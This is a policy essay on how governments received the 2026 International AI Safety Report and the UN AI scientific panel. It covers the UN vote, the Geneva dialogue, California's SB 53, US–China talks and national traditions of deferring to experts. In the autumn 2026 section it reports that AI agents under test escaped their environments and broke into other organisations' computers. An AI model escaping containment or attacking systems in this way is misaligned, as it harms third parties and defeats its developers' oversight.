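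Governments then took part in the report itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, lists 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU as having nominated advisers. These nominees only advised, so the common claim that their governments "back" the report is too strong if it means that they agree with it. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) more carefully says that the advisory panel backs the report and that governments chose the panel's members.

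The United States declined to support the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, gave no explanation when a journalist asked for one. The evidence for several of the risks had grown between the two editions, so if evidence had decided the matter, the United States should have moved closer to the report. The officials may still have disliked something in the text, but the administration had also changed in the meantime, and the new one had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier. American delegates did roughly the same with the IPCC's 1.5°C report in 2018, commenting on the text and then declining to endorse it.

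### The vote on the UN Panel

Nine days after the second report came out, the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN Panel. Such appointments often go through without a vote, but the American delegation asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

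The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected on three grounds. She invoked sovereignty, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and wanted the UN to concentrate on core missions such as peace and human rights rather than regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She added that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

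None of these reasons concerns the science, because the Panel had not yet written anything. The objection describes the Panel poorly, since its members can only assess AI and have no power to regulate it. It is more reasonable as a forecast that assessment will lead to regulation, since the ozone treaty came only a year after an international assessment. A government that does not want UN rules on AI therefore has some reason to oppose the UN's scientists before they report. In Geneva that July, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered the point about the mandate by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic and social problems.

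Americans serve on the Panel although their government opposed it in the vote. Euronews names two, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

The states that voted in favour wanted different things from the Panel. The British delegate asked its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. The EU and its partners stressed scientific independence. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) as a core issue, and Iran wanted it to hear developing countries. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. The 117 votes in favour therefore show wide support for having an assessment but give little indication of which findings those states would accept.

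### What states said in Geneva

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that when the *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to use the evidence to act together without delay. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Panel co-chair Maria Ressa said the question was whether the UN's member states would act.

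Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at 163 national delegations, with more than 60 ministers. The Panel presented its findings on the first morning. According to the United Nations' transcript of that session, *Setting the Scene*, Ressa called them "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all forty members had to agree on everything in the report. She invited ministers to read the evidence and argue with it.

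Few of them did either in public. The United Nations' transcript of the second afternoon, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, records seventeen official speakers in a row, beginning with Germany and ending with Ireland. Only the speakers for the EU and Ireland mentioned the Panel. This is a rough measure, because software made the transcript, the chairs cut some speakers off, Germany had aligned itself with the EU's statement, and other states had spoken the day before. Still, the report had been on every delegate's chair. The minister from Côte d'Ivoire said AI might add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030 and attributed the figure to a recent study, though the consultancy PwC had published it in 2017.

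The Irish minister welcomed the report and repeated her country's support for the Panel's work. That is acceptance at the second level, and it contrasts mildly with 2024, when Ireland's representative dissented from the tone of the first AI report. The EU went somewhat further. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission attached "particular importance" to the Panel, called its preliminary findings an important contribution, and said the Panel will provide a factual baseline for policymakers' decisions. This acceptance is unusual because the EU trusted the Panel in advance without adopting any particular finding. For instance, Viola did not say whether the EU agrees with the Panel that present oversight cannot manage the risk of losing control.

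In Geneva there was no procedure like the IPCC's line-by-line approval, so a government could praise the scientists and thank the organisers without taking a position on any sentence in the report. This is probably one reason why there are almost no examples of the third level of acceptance for AI.

Another reason is that many governments had come to talk about building capacity. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister asked for shared computing power and a voice in writing the rules, and China's ambassador spoke on bridging AI divides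 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). The Panel had plenty to offer these governments, including figures on how few countries control the computing power, but they had been complaining about that for years and did not need the Panel to tell them.

*CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), an observers' newsletter from CUTS International, describes the presentation of the report as a central highlight of the first day. The two officials who chaired the Dialogue later wrote a summary of it. The recurring themes CADE lists from that summary are the AI divide, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation, and do not include loss of control.

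The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adoption, growth and the export of American AI, and did not mention the Panel in the recorded part of her speech, which breaks off mid-sentence. She told the delegates that industry is "intimately aware" of the state and direction of AI development, and "Government is not." Haas's theory begins with similar uncertainty in government, but the American government named companies as its advisers.

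Governments will have few further chances to respond together to the Panel. Tanner and colleagues point out that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, although the Panel will sit until 2029.

### Laws and policies that draw on the reports

Some of the better evidence of influence comes from California, which took no part in the international process. Its SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the reporting rules cover four categories of risk and draw on two expert reports, one by California's own advisers and the other the International AI Safety Report. The law's history supports their account. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. They reported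 in June 2025, three months before SB 53 passed, and the law adopted part of their advice.

The international report was only one of the two sources, and probably the lesser one. California would very likely have passed some law on frontier AI without it, because legislators had already tried once. The report may have influenced only how the law sorts the risks. That could still matter, because categories from a scientific report can spread from one legislature to the next. New York and California, for example, have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

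China may be a second case. Participants in the same meeting said that the report's three broad categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping how officials there track problems. But the remarks are anonymous and second-hand, the published summary does not identify the law, and the categories are general enough that Chinese drafters could have arrived at them independently. Chinese officials also have their own platform for the subject. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair of the July summit in Shanghai asked countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models and backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to set it up.

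The International AI Safety Report's effect on the EU is harder to judge. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before the report's first full edition, so the report cannot have caused it. The Act requires officials to take account of international approaches when they draw up the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, while he was leading the report. Haas expected experts to gain influence through such posts, but because Bengio held both roles, the report's effect on the code cannot be separated from his own.

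In the summer of 2026, when Viola praised the Panel, the EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by sixteen months. The postponement does not contradict the praise, since those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit rather than loss of control over frontier systems, but it does show that welcoming the Panel's work commits governments to little.

Ministers may also mention a law alongside a report that has little to do with it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a discussion in Delhi between Bengio and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, two weeks after the second report appeared. Teo said that officials have to turn the science into "operable guardrails", and compared AI to aircraft, which Singapore does not build but has to keep safe. Her example was a law from the previous year that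 requires online services to remove harmful images once someone has notified them. The law addresses a harm that the report describes, but it predates the 2026 edition, and she did not say that the 2025 edition had influenced it.

Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, suggested in Delhi that a step is missing between the evidence and the law. Scientists could set out several policies and the likely effects of each, without choosing among them. They would still be assessing risks rather than managing them, and a minister without scientific staff would get something closer to a decision. But a government that objected to one option would then have a reason to distrust the whole report.

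### The autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Official statements about AI became more urgent after that.

Bengio addressed the Security Council on 23 September (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*), basing his case on those incidents and on the companies' admission that their products pose catastrophic risks. He mentioned neither of the assessments he leads. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the Council, so its members heard the warning from the people responsible for the systems as well as from a critic.

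Bengio had also briefed the Council in September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes that debate, where members worried about military misuse and inequality and disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or country by country. A year later, he told the Council he was encouraged that leaders of many countries had called that week for control of frontier AI. If his impression is right, governments' attitudes had shifted even though the same expert was briefing them. Two major reports had also come out in between, so the comparison can't show whether the incidents caused the shift. But Bengio chose to talk about the incidents when he had a few minutes to persuade the Council.

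He also asked for licences for frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance for its developers. These are proposals for managing the risk rather than assessing it, and they give a government that dislikes licensing an easy excuse to discount both assessments.

Two days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

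On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord, and The Brussels Times described it as mainly self-regulation. An outside auditor, if really independent, would partly address the UN Panel's complaint about reliance on developers' goodwill. There is no sign that the accord's drafters had the Panel in mind.

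Trump and Xi met again in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. No written statement from the talks included this. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but also that "we have to watch it".

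A few days later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked for comparable risk assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, but acknowledged that no single model would suit every country, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. At the close, he called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. The Brussels Times reported that he wanted the framework in place by 2027, with independent oversight, which is a much bigger request than beginning discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue either request.

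In a video message to Bridgetown, Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. If France and its partners imposed that condition, they would be acting at the fourth level on the danger itself. Whether they would also be acting on an assessment depends on the reasons they gave.

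In July, Guterres had asked leaders to act on the Panel's evidence. In press accounts of his remarks at Bridgetown, he gave other grounds: cyberattacks, technological outages, systems behaving in ways their developers had not anticipated, and the developers' own warnings. The accounts do not mention the Panel, whose members he had proposed, but they are short and he may well have mentioned it. The reporters, at least, seem to have found the incidents and the companies more newsworthy than the science.

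### Why Washington talked to Beijing

The American government voted against the UN Panel in February, and in September it agreed to discuss some of the same dangers with its main rival. Lovelace had objected to regulation and to the UN as a place for governing AI, but she had not said that AI was safe. A dialogue between two governments involves neither the UN nor regulation, so Washington could agree to it without reversing its position, though this does not explain why it wanted to.

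The reports are a weak explanation. American officials do not seem to have cited them. The November understanding was about military decisions, which the UN Panel's mandate excludes. The dialogue's name uses the vocabulary of Trump and the AI companies, while the scientists write about general-purpose or frontier AI. The Panel published its brief on the summer's main incident on 21 September, only four days before the announcement, and officials usually prepare a summit for longer than that. The reports may have influenced the Chinese side, if the remarks about Chinese law are right. Yet when participants in Tanner and colleagues' July meeting discussed what might make Beijing take catastrophic risk seriously, some said only evidence of human-level AI would do it, and others thought American actions and new models had already begun to. Neither group seems to have expected a scientific report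 to persuade Beijing.

The incidents explain the agreement better. Two governments might want a channel for AI incidents after learning that AI agents had attacked outside computers without anyone ordering it, since either could mistake such an attack for a deliberate one by the other. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, as the agreement followed the disclosures by about two months.

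But some of this had started earlier. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding mostly extends that idea. The Trump administration had also turned to the security of frontier models before the incidents became public, so the incident disclosed in mid-July cannot explain the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a secret process for designating the most powerful models and asks developers to give the government up to thirty days of access before release. The access is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licences. By July the government had also put a hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

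The companies probably influenced the order. It tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which suggests that officials were worried about how well the newest models find them, and the companies knew most about that. Strickland said as much in Geneva. General warnings from the companies cannot be the whole explanation, because their leaders had been giving them since at least 2023, when several signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. As Bengio told the Security Council, many people suspect that such warnings are a marketing stunt. A company's admission that its product has broken into another firm's computers is harder to dismiss as marketing, since it exposes the company to lawsuits and regulators. The incidents may have mattered mainly because they made officials believe the companies' earlier warnings.

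Diplomatic interest would explain why the two governments chose a dialogue over a treaty and left the November understanding unwritten. Leaders at a summit need something to announce, and talks about AI are much easier to offer than concessions on trade or chips. A bilateral channel also lets the two governments that lead in AI keep control of the subject. Diplomatic interest explains less well why they picked AI incidents, since leaders who want an easy announcement have many subjects to choose from.

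The most plausible account is that the incidents and the companies' disclosures made the danger seem real to American officials, and that diplomatic convenience then determined their response. The scientific reports seem to have contributed little to the American decision. They have probably had more effect in places like California, where legislators already wanted to act and needed a way to sort the risks. Memos from before the September summit that cite the Panel or the International AI Safety Report would be good evidence against this account. An agreement between the United States and China to define a reportable incident in terms that the scientists introduced would be weaker evidence against it.

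## How countries differ in their deference to experts

The EU and Ireland received the UN Panel's first findings more warmly than most governments did. Different interests explain some of this, but countries may also differ in how much they generally defer to experts. If they do, even governments with similar interests could receive the same report differently.

Deference to experts can mean that the public trusts scientists, that officials rely on advisers, or that advisory bodies have formal power, such as a legal right to be consulted. A country can have one of these without the others. The University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science* ranks the United States 12th of 68 countries on public trust in scientists, three places above Britain. Yet in 2020 President Trump often flouted his own health experts' advice, as Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Stephen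 Hilgartner of Cornell recall in Verfassungsblog's *A Stress Test for Politics* (2021).

According to *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005), German laws often specify in detail who sits on an expert committee, which gives advisers a secure formal position. But in *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey of seven European countries, German respondents' odds of trusting scientists were about a fifth lower than French respondents' odds.

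### How much the public trusts scientists

The ranking from Bath comes from the broadest recent survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the same online questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, and weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender and education. Respondents answered twelve questions about whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other people's views. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high).

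The worldwide average score for trust in scientists was 3.62. Country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, according to SWPS University's *How much do we trust scientists*, so no surveyed country's public distrusted scientists on the whole. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that China was near the middle. Overall, 78 percent of people considered scientists qualified and 57 percent considered them honest, but only 42 percent thought they pay attention to others' views.

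The exact ranks deserve little weight. Cologna and colleagues found that answers to their twelve questions were related to one another in much the same way in every country, but could not show that equal trust produces equal scores in different languages. A small gap between two countries may therefore reflect translation, or a local habit of choosing high numbers. India came second with 4.26, but the survey there was online and in English, so its sample probably included too large a share of educated people.

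Political leaders may shape how much people trust scientists. Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust and political orientation in most countries. In the United States, however, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, while in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa people on the right trusted them more. The researchers suggest that these differences depend on which party's leaders have encouraged their supporters to doubt scientists. If this is right, a government that dismisses expert advice may be creating some of the public distrust that it later uses to justify doing so.

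*Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (Marques, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 percent of the survey's respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only about a fifth disagreed. Governments can therefore hardly cite public opinion as a reason to ignore experts in general. But the questionnaire defined scientists as people who study subjects like medicine, physics and history, and it had no questions about AI researchers. People might trust AI researchers less, because many of them work for the companies whose products they assess.

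### Who counts as an expert

A public that trusts experts still has to decide who counts as one. Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemology" for a country's settled ways of testing and trusting claims to knowledge in public life. Her *Civic Epistemologies* defines it by what the public expects of the state when officials produce, test and use knowledge. She developed the idea by comparing how Britain, Germany and the United States regulate biotechnology. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) found systematic differences between the three on subjects such as stem cells and assisted reproduction, although all three had access to the same biology.

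| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an expert | Someone with high professional standing | Someone with good judgement and a record of public service | Someone who can speak for a wider field or group |
| What makes advice trustworthy | Sound methods, checked by other specialists | The quality of the individuals who give it | A committee that includes every relevant viewpoint |
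| How it tends to go wrong | Constant accusations that politics or money has corrupted the science | A small group shares the same mistake | The committee sees no need to listen to outsiders |

Jasanoff illustrates the weakness of the British approach with "mad cow" disease in the 1990s, when the government relied on a narrow group of trusted people who misjudged a problem too complex for them. By April 2000, British officials expected the crisis to cost the public sector £3.7 billion.

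The American case is a dispute over procedure. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed that outside specialists review much of the science behind federal rules. The first draft restricted reviewers whose research the regulators had funded, but the office dropped this one-sided restriction after scientists and others objected. Jasanoff interprets the proposal as using the language of scientific integrity to shift power from the regulators to the White House. An American official who wants to defeat a rule has good reason to attack the science behind it, because Americans expect good science to be free of politics.

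In Germany, the same official would do better to complain that the committee had left someone out. Once a German committee includes all the recognised viewpoints, its members tend to treat the matter as settled by reason, and a citizen with a new objection has no obvious place in the process.

These types fit the AI assessments quite well. The International AI Safety Report looks British because it relies heavily on one eminent chair. The UN Panel looks more German because it balances regions and nationalities, but any international body is bound to care about regional balance, so this resemblance may not mean much. Much of the criticism of the Panel fits the American type because it concerns undeclared interests and possible bias.

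### Are the types too tidy?

One objection is that countries mix these habits. American law requires federal advisory committees to balance the views of their members, which is supposed to be the German method. British panels often include people who represent social interests as well as technical specialties. Jasanoff mentions both facts and treats the types as tendencies. That is reasonable, but a tendency with many exceptions is hard to test, because a supporter can count any case that doesn't fit as an exception.

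The types may also lead us to attribute to culture differences that interests explain. In 2004 the United States took the EU to the World Trade Organization over genetically modified crops, accusing it of keeping out imports without scientific grounds. Americans and Europeans did disagree about how to handle uncertainty, but American farmers also had a financial interest in exporting their crops. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of Jasanoff's work in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that policymakers in each place used science to legitimate whatever political line they preferred. If so, a country's civic epistemology may determine how officials defend a position more than which position they take.

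The types also describe whole countries, although people within a country can disagree sharply. In March 2021, 82 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that Covid-19 was a major threat to Americans' health. A theory about how Americans test knowledge does little to explain that gap. AI poses a further problem for national types because many of the people who assess it trained in one country, work in another and read the same papers.

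These objections make the types less reliable as predictions, but the types are still useful, especially for working out which complaint about a report will damage it most with a given government.

### Why similar advice had different effects in the pandemic

Covid-19 allowed a comparison on a larger scale, because governments faced the same virus at the same time and had much the same research to draw on. *Comparative Covid Response* (2021), a study led by Jasanoff and Hilgartner, examines how sixteen core countries, from Australia to the United States, and two affiliated ones, Indonesia and Peru, responded. More than 60 researchers from 38 institutions took part, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fallacies, hard truths and lessons learned*. The study is qualitative, so national teams described and interpreted events in their countries rather than estimating the effect of one factor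 on another.

The researchers looked at health, the economy and politics together and found three patterns in the first year, which they named control, consensus and chaos. Some countries, such as Taiwan, kept control in most or all of these areas. Others, such as Germany, reached a basic consensus on what to do but suffered heavy economic losses. In a third group, which included the United States, people fought over the goals as well as the measures.

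Preparedness did not explain how well countries did. Several countries with top scores on the Global Health Security Index, which rates readiness for epidemics, did worse than countries that scored far lower. Jasanoff and colleagues found that people complied better where they had a tradition of acting together against social problems or a history of deferring to public authorities. Good scientific advice had less effect where people were alienated from politics and did not trust the government.

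Leaders also appealed to different ideas of what citizens owe the state. According to Verfassungsblog, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, called his country's first restrictions an "intelligent lockdown" because they depended on people understanding the reasons for them. Sweden refused to lock down its economy early on. Its health authorities follow a doctrine of proportionality that permits extreme limits on freedom only in war. Swedish officials could therefore agree with their neighbours' assessment of the virus and still disagree about how to manage the risk.

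The study has two weaknesses as a test of deference. The researchers sorted countries partly by how much political conflict they had, so it is not very surprising that the "chaos" countries had less trust in political institutions. The countries' standing also changed. Germany did well at first, but by April 2021 it trailed the United States in vaccination, though far fewer Germans had died per capita. A country's civic epistemology presumably did not change in those months, so it cannot explain the whole record.

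The two bodies of evidence also seem to conflict. Jasanoff and Hilgartner report a strong connection between trust in political institutions and trust in experts. Cologna and colleagues compared their country averages with an earlier survey's figures on trust in government and found a correlation of only 0.138. With so few countries, the true figure could plausibly be between about −0.11 and 0.37, so a modest link is possible but a strong one looks unlikely.

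Both findings could be right, because they concern different situations. The survey asked people what they think of scientists in general. In the pandemic, the scientists on television were speaking for the state and telling people to stay at home, so people's feelings about the government plausibly affected whether they listened. In some countries with corrupt governments, people may trust scientists more because they see them as an alternative to politicians.

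Lockdowns and masks work only if millions of citizens cooperate, while rules on frontier AI would mainly bind a few companies. Public trust is therefore less important to an AI assessment than it was to health advice, at least until something goes badly wrong. The assessment depends more on what officials think of their advisers.

### Washington

In the United States, the main official source of advice on frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it test their advanced models. CAISI can report its findings to the rest of the government and recommend a response, but it cannot stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the government's largest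 single source of expertise in testing such models.

A finding by CAISI's staff competes with advice from other agencies and officials, who have their own access to the president and are mostly closer to the White House. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the executive order of June 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence and led the trade talks that produced the dialogue with China. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

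Party politics affects the advisers themselves. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon afterwards, and in June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept many of its functions.

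In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic, a company in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order.

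Burns's removal partly fits Jasanoff's account of the United States. His opponents objected to his connections, as Americans in such disputes usually do. But her account also implies that Americans recognize experts by their professional standing, whereas Burns's opponents held his experience at a leading AI company against him. Like the UN Panel, any government that wants advisers who have worked on frontier models will face this problem.

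The same administration that dropped "safety" from the institute's name then ordered classified tests of frontier models. The June order puts national security agencies in charge of the tests, in coordination with CAISI, and concentrates on cyberattacks. American officials seem to have found it easier to accept that a model can be dangerous when their own agencies presented this as a security issue than when scientists abroad presented it as a safety issue. The drawbacks are that loss of control gets less attention in a process designed for cyber defence, and that outsiders cannot check classified results.

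### Beijing

Chinese scientists reach their government through institutions that belong to the state or depend on it. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents, Singer and colleagues describe it as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the industry ministry.

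CnAISDA's main jobs are to represent China abroad and advise the government. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It does not test models, though some of its members do. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who announced the launch, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government she meant.

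The individuals matter more than the association. Andrew Yao, who helped convene the international dialogues on AI safety, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Academics are often a main channel for policy ideas in China, so people like these may get a better hearing from their government than American professors get from theirs.

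Some evidence suggests that China's leaders have listened to experts. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, it warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The first statement came seven months before CnAISDA existed, so the association cannot have prompted it, though its future members might have. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders, but they believe the government supports it mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions.

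Access of this kind probably makes the scientists somewhat less independent. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and universities keep their research in line with national goals. Scientists can still express alarm, as Yao did at a conference in Shanghai in 2024 when he said that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But a warning about humanity as a whole does not offend any particular person or group. A harder test of independence would be for a member of CnAISDA to report publicly that a leading Chinese company's model was unsafe and should be withdrawn.

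In her article on the launch, Fu Ying disputed Bengio's concerns about releasing powerful models openly and argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Many computer scientists agree with her, and she may be right. But Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so a foreign reader cannot tell whether she was giving a technical judgement or defending a national industry. Foreigners have similar doubts about American officials who call voluntary rules sufficient.

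### Brussels, Delhi and states with few specialists

The EU has given its scientific advisers more formal power than the US or China has. The AI Act provides for a panel of experts who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand information, test the model and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a company that refuses. The Commission may disregard an alert, but it would do so knowing that its own experts had warned it in writing. The Act requires these experts to be independent of AI developers, which avoids the kind of dispute that ended Burns's appointment but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

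India seems to combine very high public trust with a young advisory system. It announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and, like France and Canada, divided the work among existing institutions. Singer and colleagues note that neither India nor France mentioned when launching their institutes that advanced AI might be hard to control. In November 2025, India's IT ministry issued guidelines proposing an expert committee to advise a group of officials from across the government. An assessment focused on loss of control would therefore reach Indian officials through people with a broader task.

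Many countries have hardly any experts to consult, even where trust in scientists is high, as in Nigeria and Kenya, which came third and fourth in the trust survey. Few governments would spend as much on testing other countries' products as Britain, whose institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. They can share the work instead, as Singapore did when it collaborated with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. CnAISDA has proposed that the leading AI countries help others build platforms for safety testing. This would be useful, but tests supplied by China or the United States will reflect the supplier's view of what to test for.

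For governments without their own AI experts, an international report is the closest thing to an adviser. These governments are in one sense the easiest to persuade, because they have no experts to contradict the report. But a minister with nobody to explain the findings can do little with them, so such a government's endorsement may show only that it had no reason to object.

### Expertise without authority

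Asia Society argues that Washington and Beijing share a weakness it calls the expertise-authority gap: the people who know how to test frontier models have little power, and those with power often cannot test them. The main American example is CAISI, which can test models but has little power. In China, the Cyberspace Administration controls whether a company may offer an AI service to the public, and the ministries for industry, science and public security also have roles in AI policy. No Chinese agency has both the skill to judge the risks of frontier models and clear responsibility for doing so. The foreign ministry represents China abroad and relies on outside scholars for technical knowledge.

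The claim is broadly right but slightly overstated. American nuclear officials have both expertise and authority in their field, and the National Security Agency has a good deal of both on cyberattacks. China's Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments before it approves a model, although Chinese rules have mostly covered politically sensitive content. The gap between expertise and authority is widest for risks that no existing agency is responsible for, and loss of control over AI is the clearest example.

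Asia Society also says the gap explains why leaders' promises produce so little cooperation. It cites the May 2024 talks in Geneva, where diplomats and White House staff led the American side without an institution that could follow up. The talks lapsed after the change of president, which is consistent with the argument, but a new president with different priorities might have ended a well-staffed process too.

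Some separation between experts and authority is also desirable because it keeps assessing a risk apart from managing it. The American and Chinese arrangements fall short because nobody with authority has to listen to the testers or respond to them. The EU's alert comes closer, since experts decide when to issue it and the Commission decides how to respond. Unless the United States and China adopt something similar, an international assessment may convince their specialists without changing government decisions.

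### One text or several

A single text can probably convince most countries of the facts if the network producing it prepares for several kinds of challenge. The network could publish its methods and its members' interests for readers who test knowledge as Americans do, choose authors with a record of public service for the British, and include a wide range of viewpoints for the Germans. These measures are mostly compatible. Replying publicly to comments would help everywhere, since people in the 68-country survey doubted scientists' openness more than their competence.

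But some demands conflict. If governments choose the experts so that each region feels represented, American critics may see the science as political. If a few eminent scientists choose one another, countries outside their circle will object. No procedure would have satisfied the American delegate who voted against the UN Panel, because she objected to the UN having the job at all.

National bodies will therefore have to restate the findings, and China shows how this can work. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only three Chinese companies signed. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later wrote a domestic version, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The two sets of promises differ, and Chinese companies have good reasons to sign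 whatever their ministry supports, but the idea spread much further once it came from a Chinese institution. Similarly, China's national framework on AI safety, which a standards committee revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with its own system for grading the risks.

Restating a finding can also change it. American officials have turned a broad concern about frontier AI into a narrower one about cyberattacks, and Chinese officials have often used "safety" to include control of political speech. Two governments could each accept a national version of the same report and later discover that they had accepted different things. To prevent this, the international text should contain the parts that must not vary, such as definitions, test results and the experts' range of estimates. National bodies can then explain what these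 mean for local law and industry, and should state where they depart from the original. Countries without such a body will need help from the experts who wrote the report, or will have to depend on another country's version.

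## What international health advice shows

Governments have taken joint expert advice on disease for much longer than on AI, and official reviewers have examined what went wrong with some of it. Much of this advice comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which works under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. The present version took effect in 2007 and binds nearly every country. When officials learn of an outbreak, they must assess whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify WHO within 24 hours.

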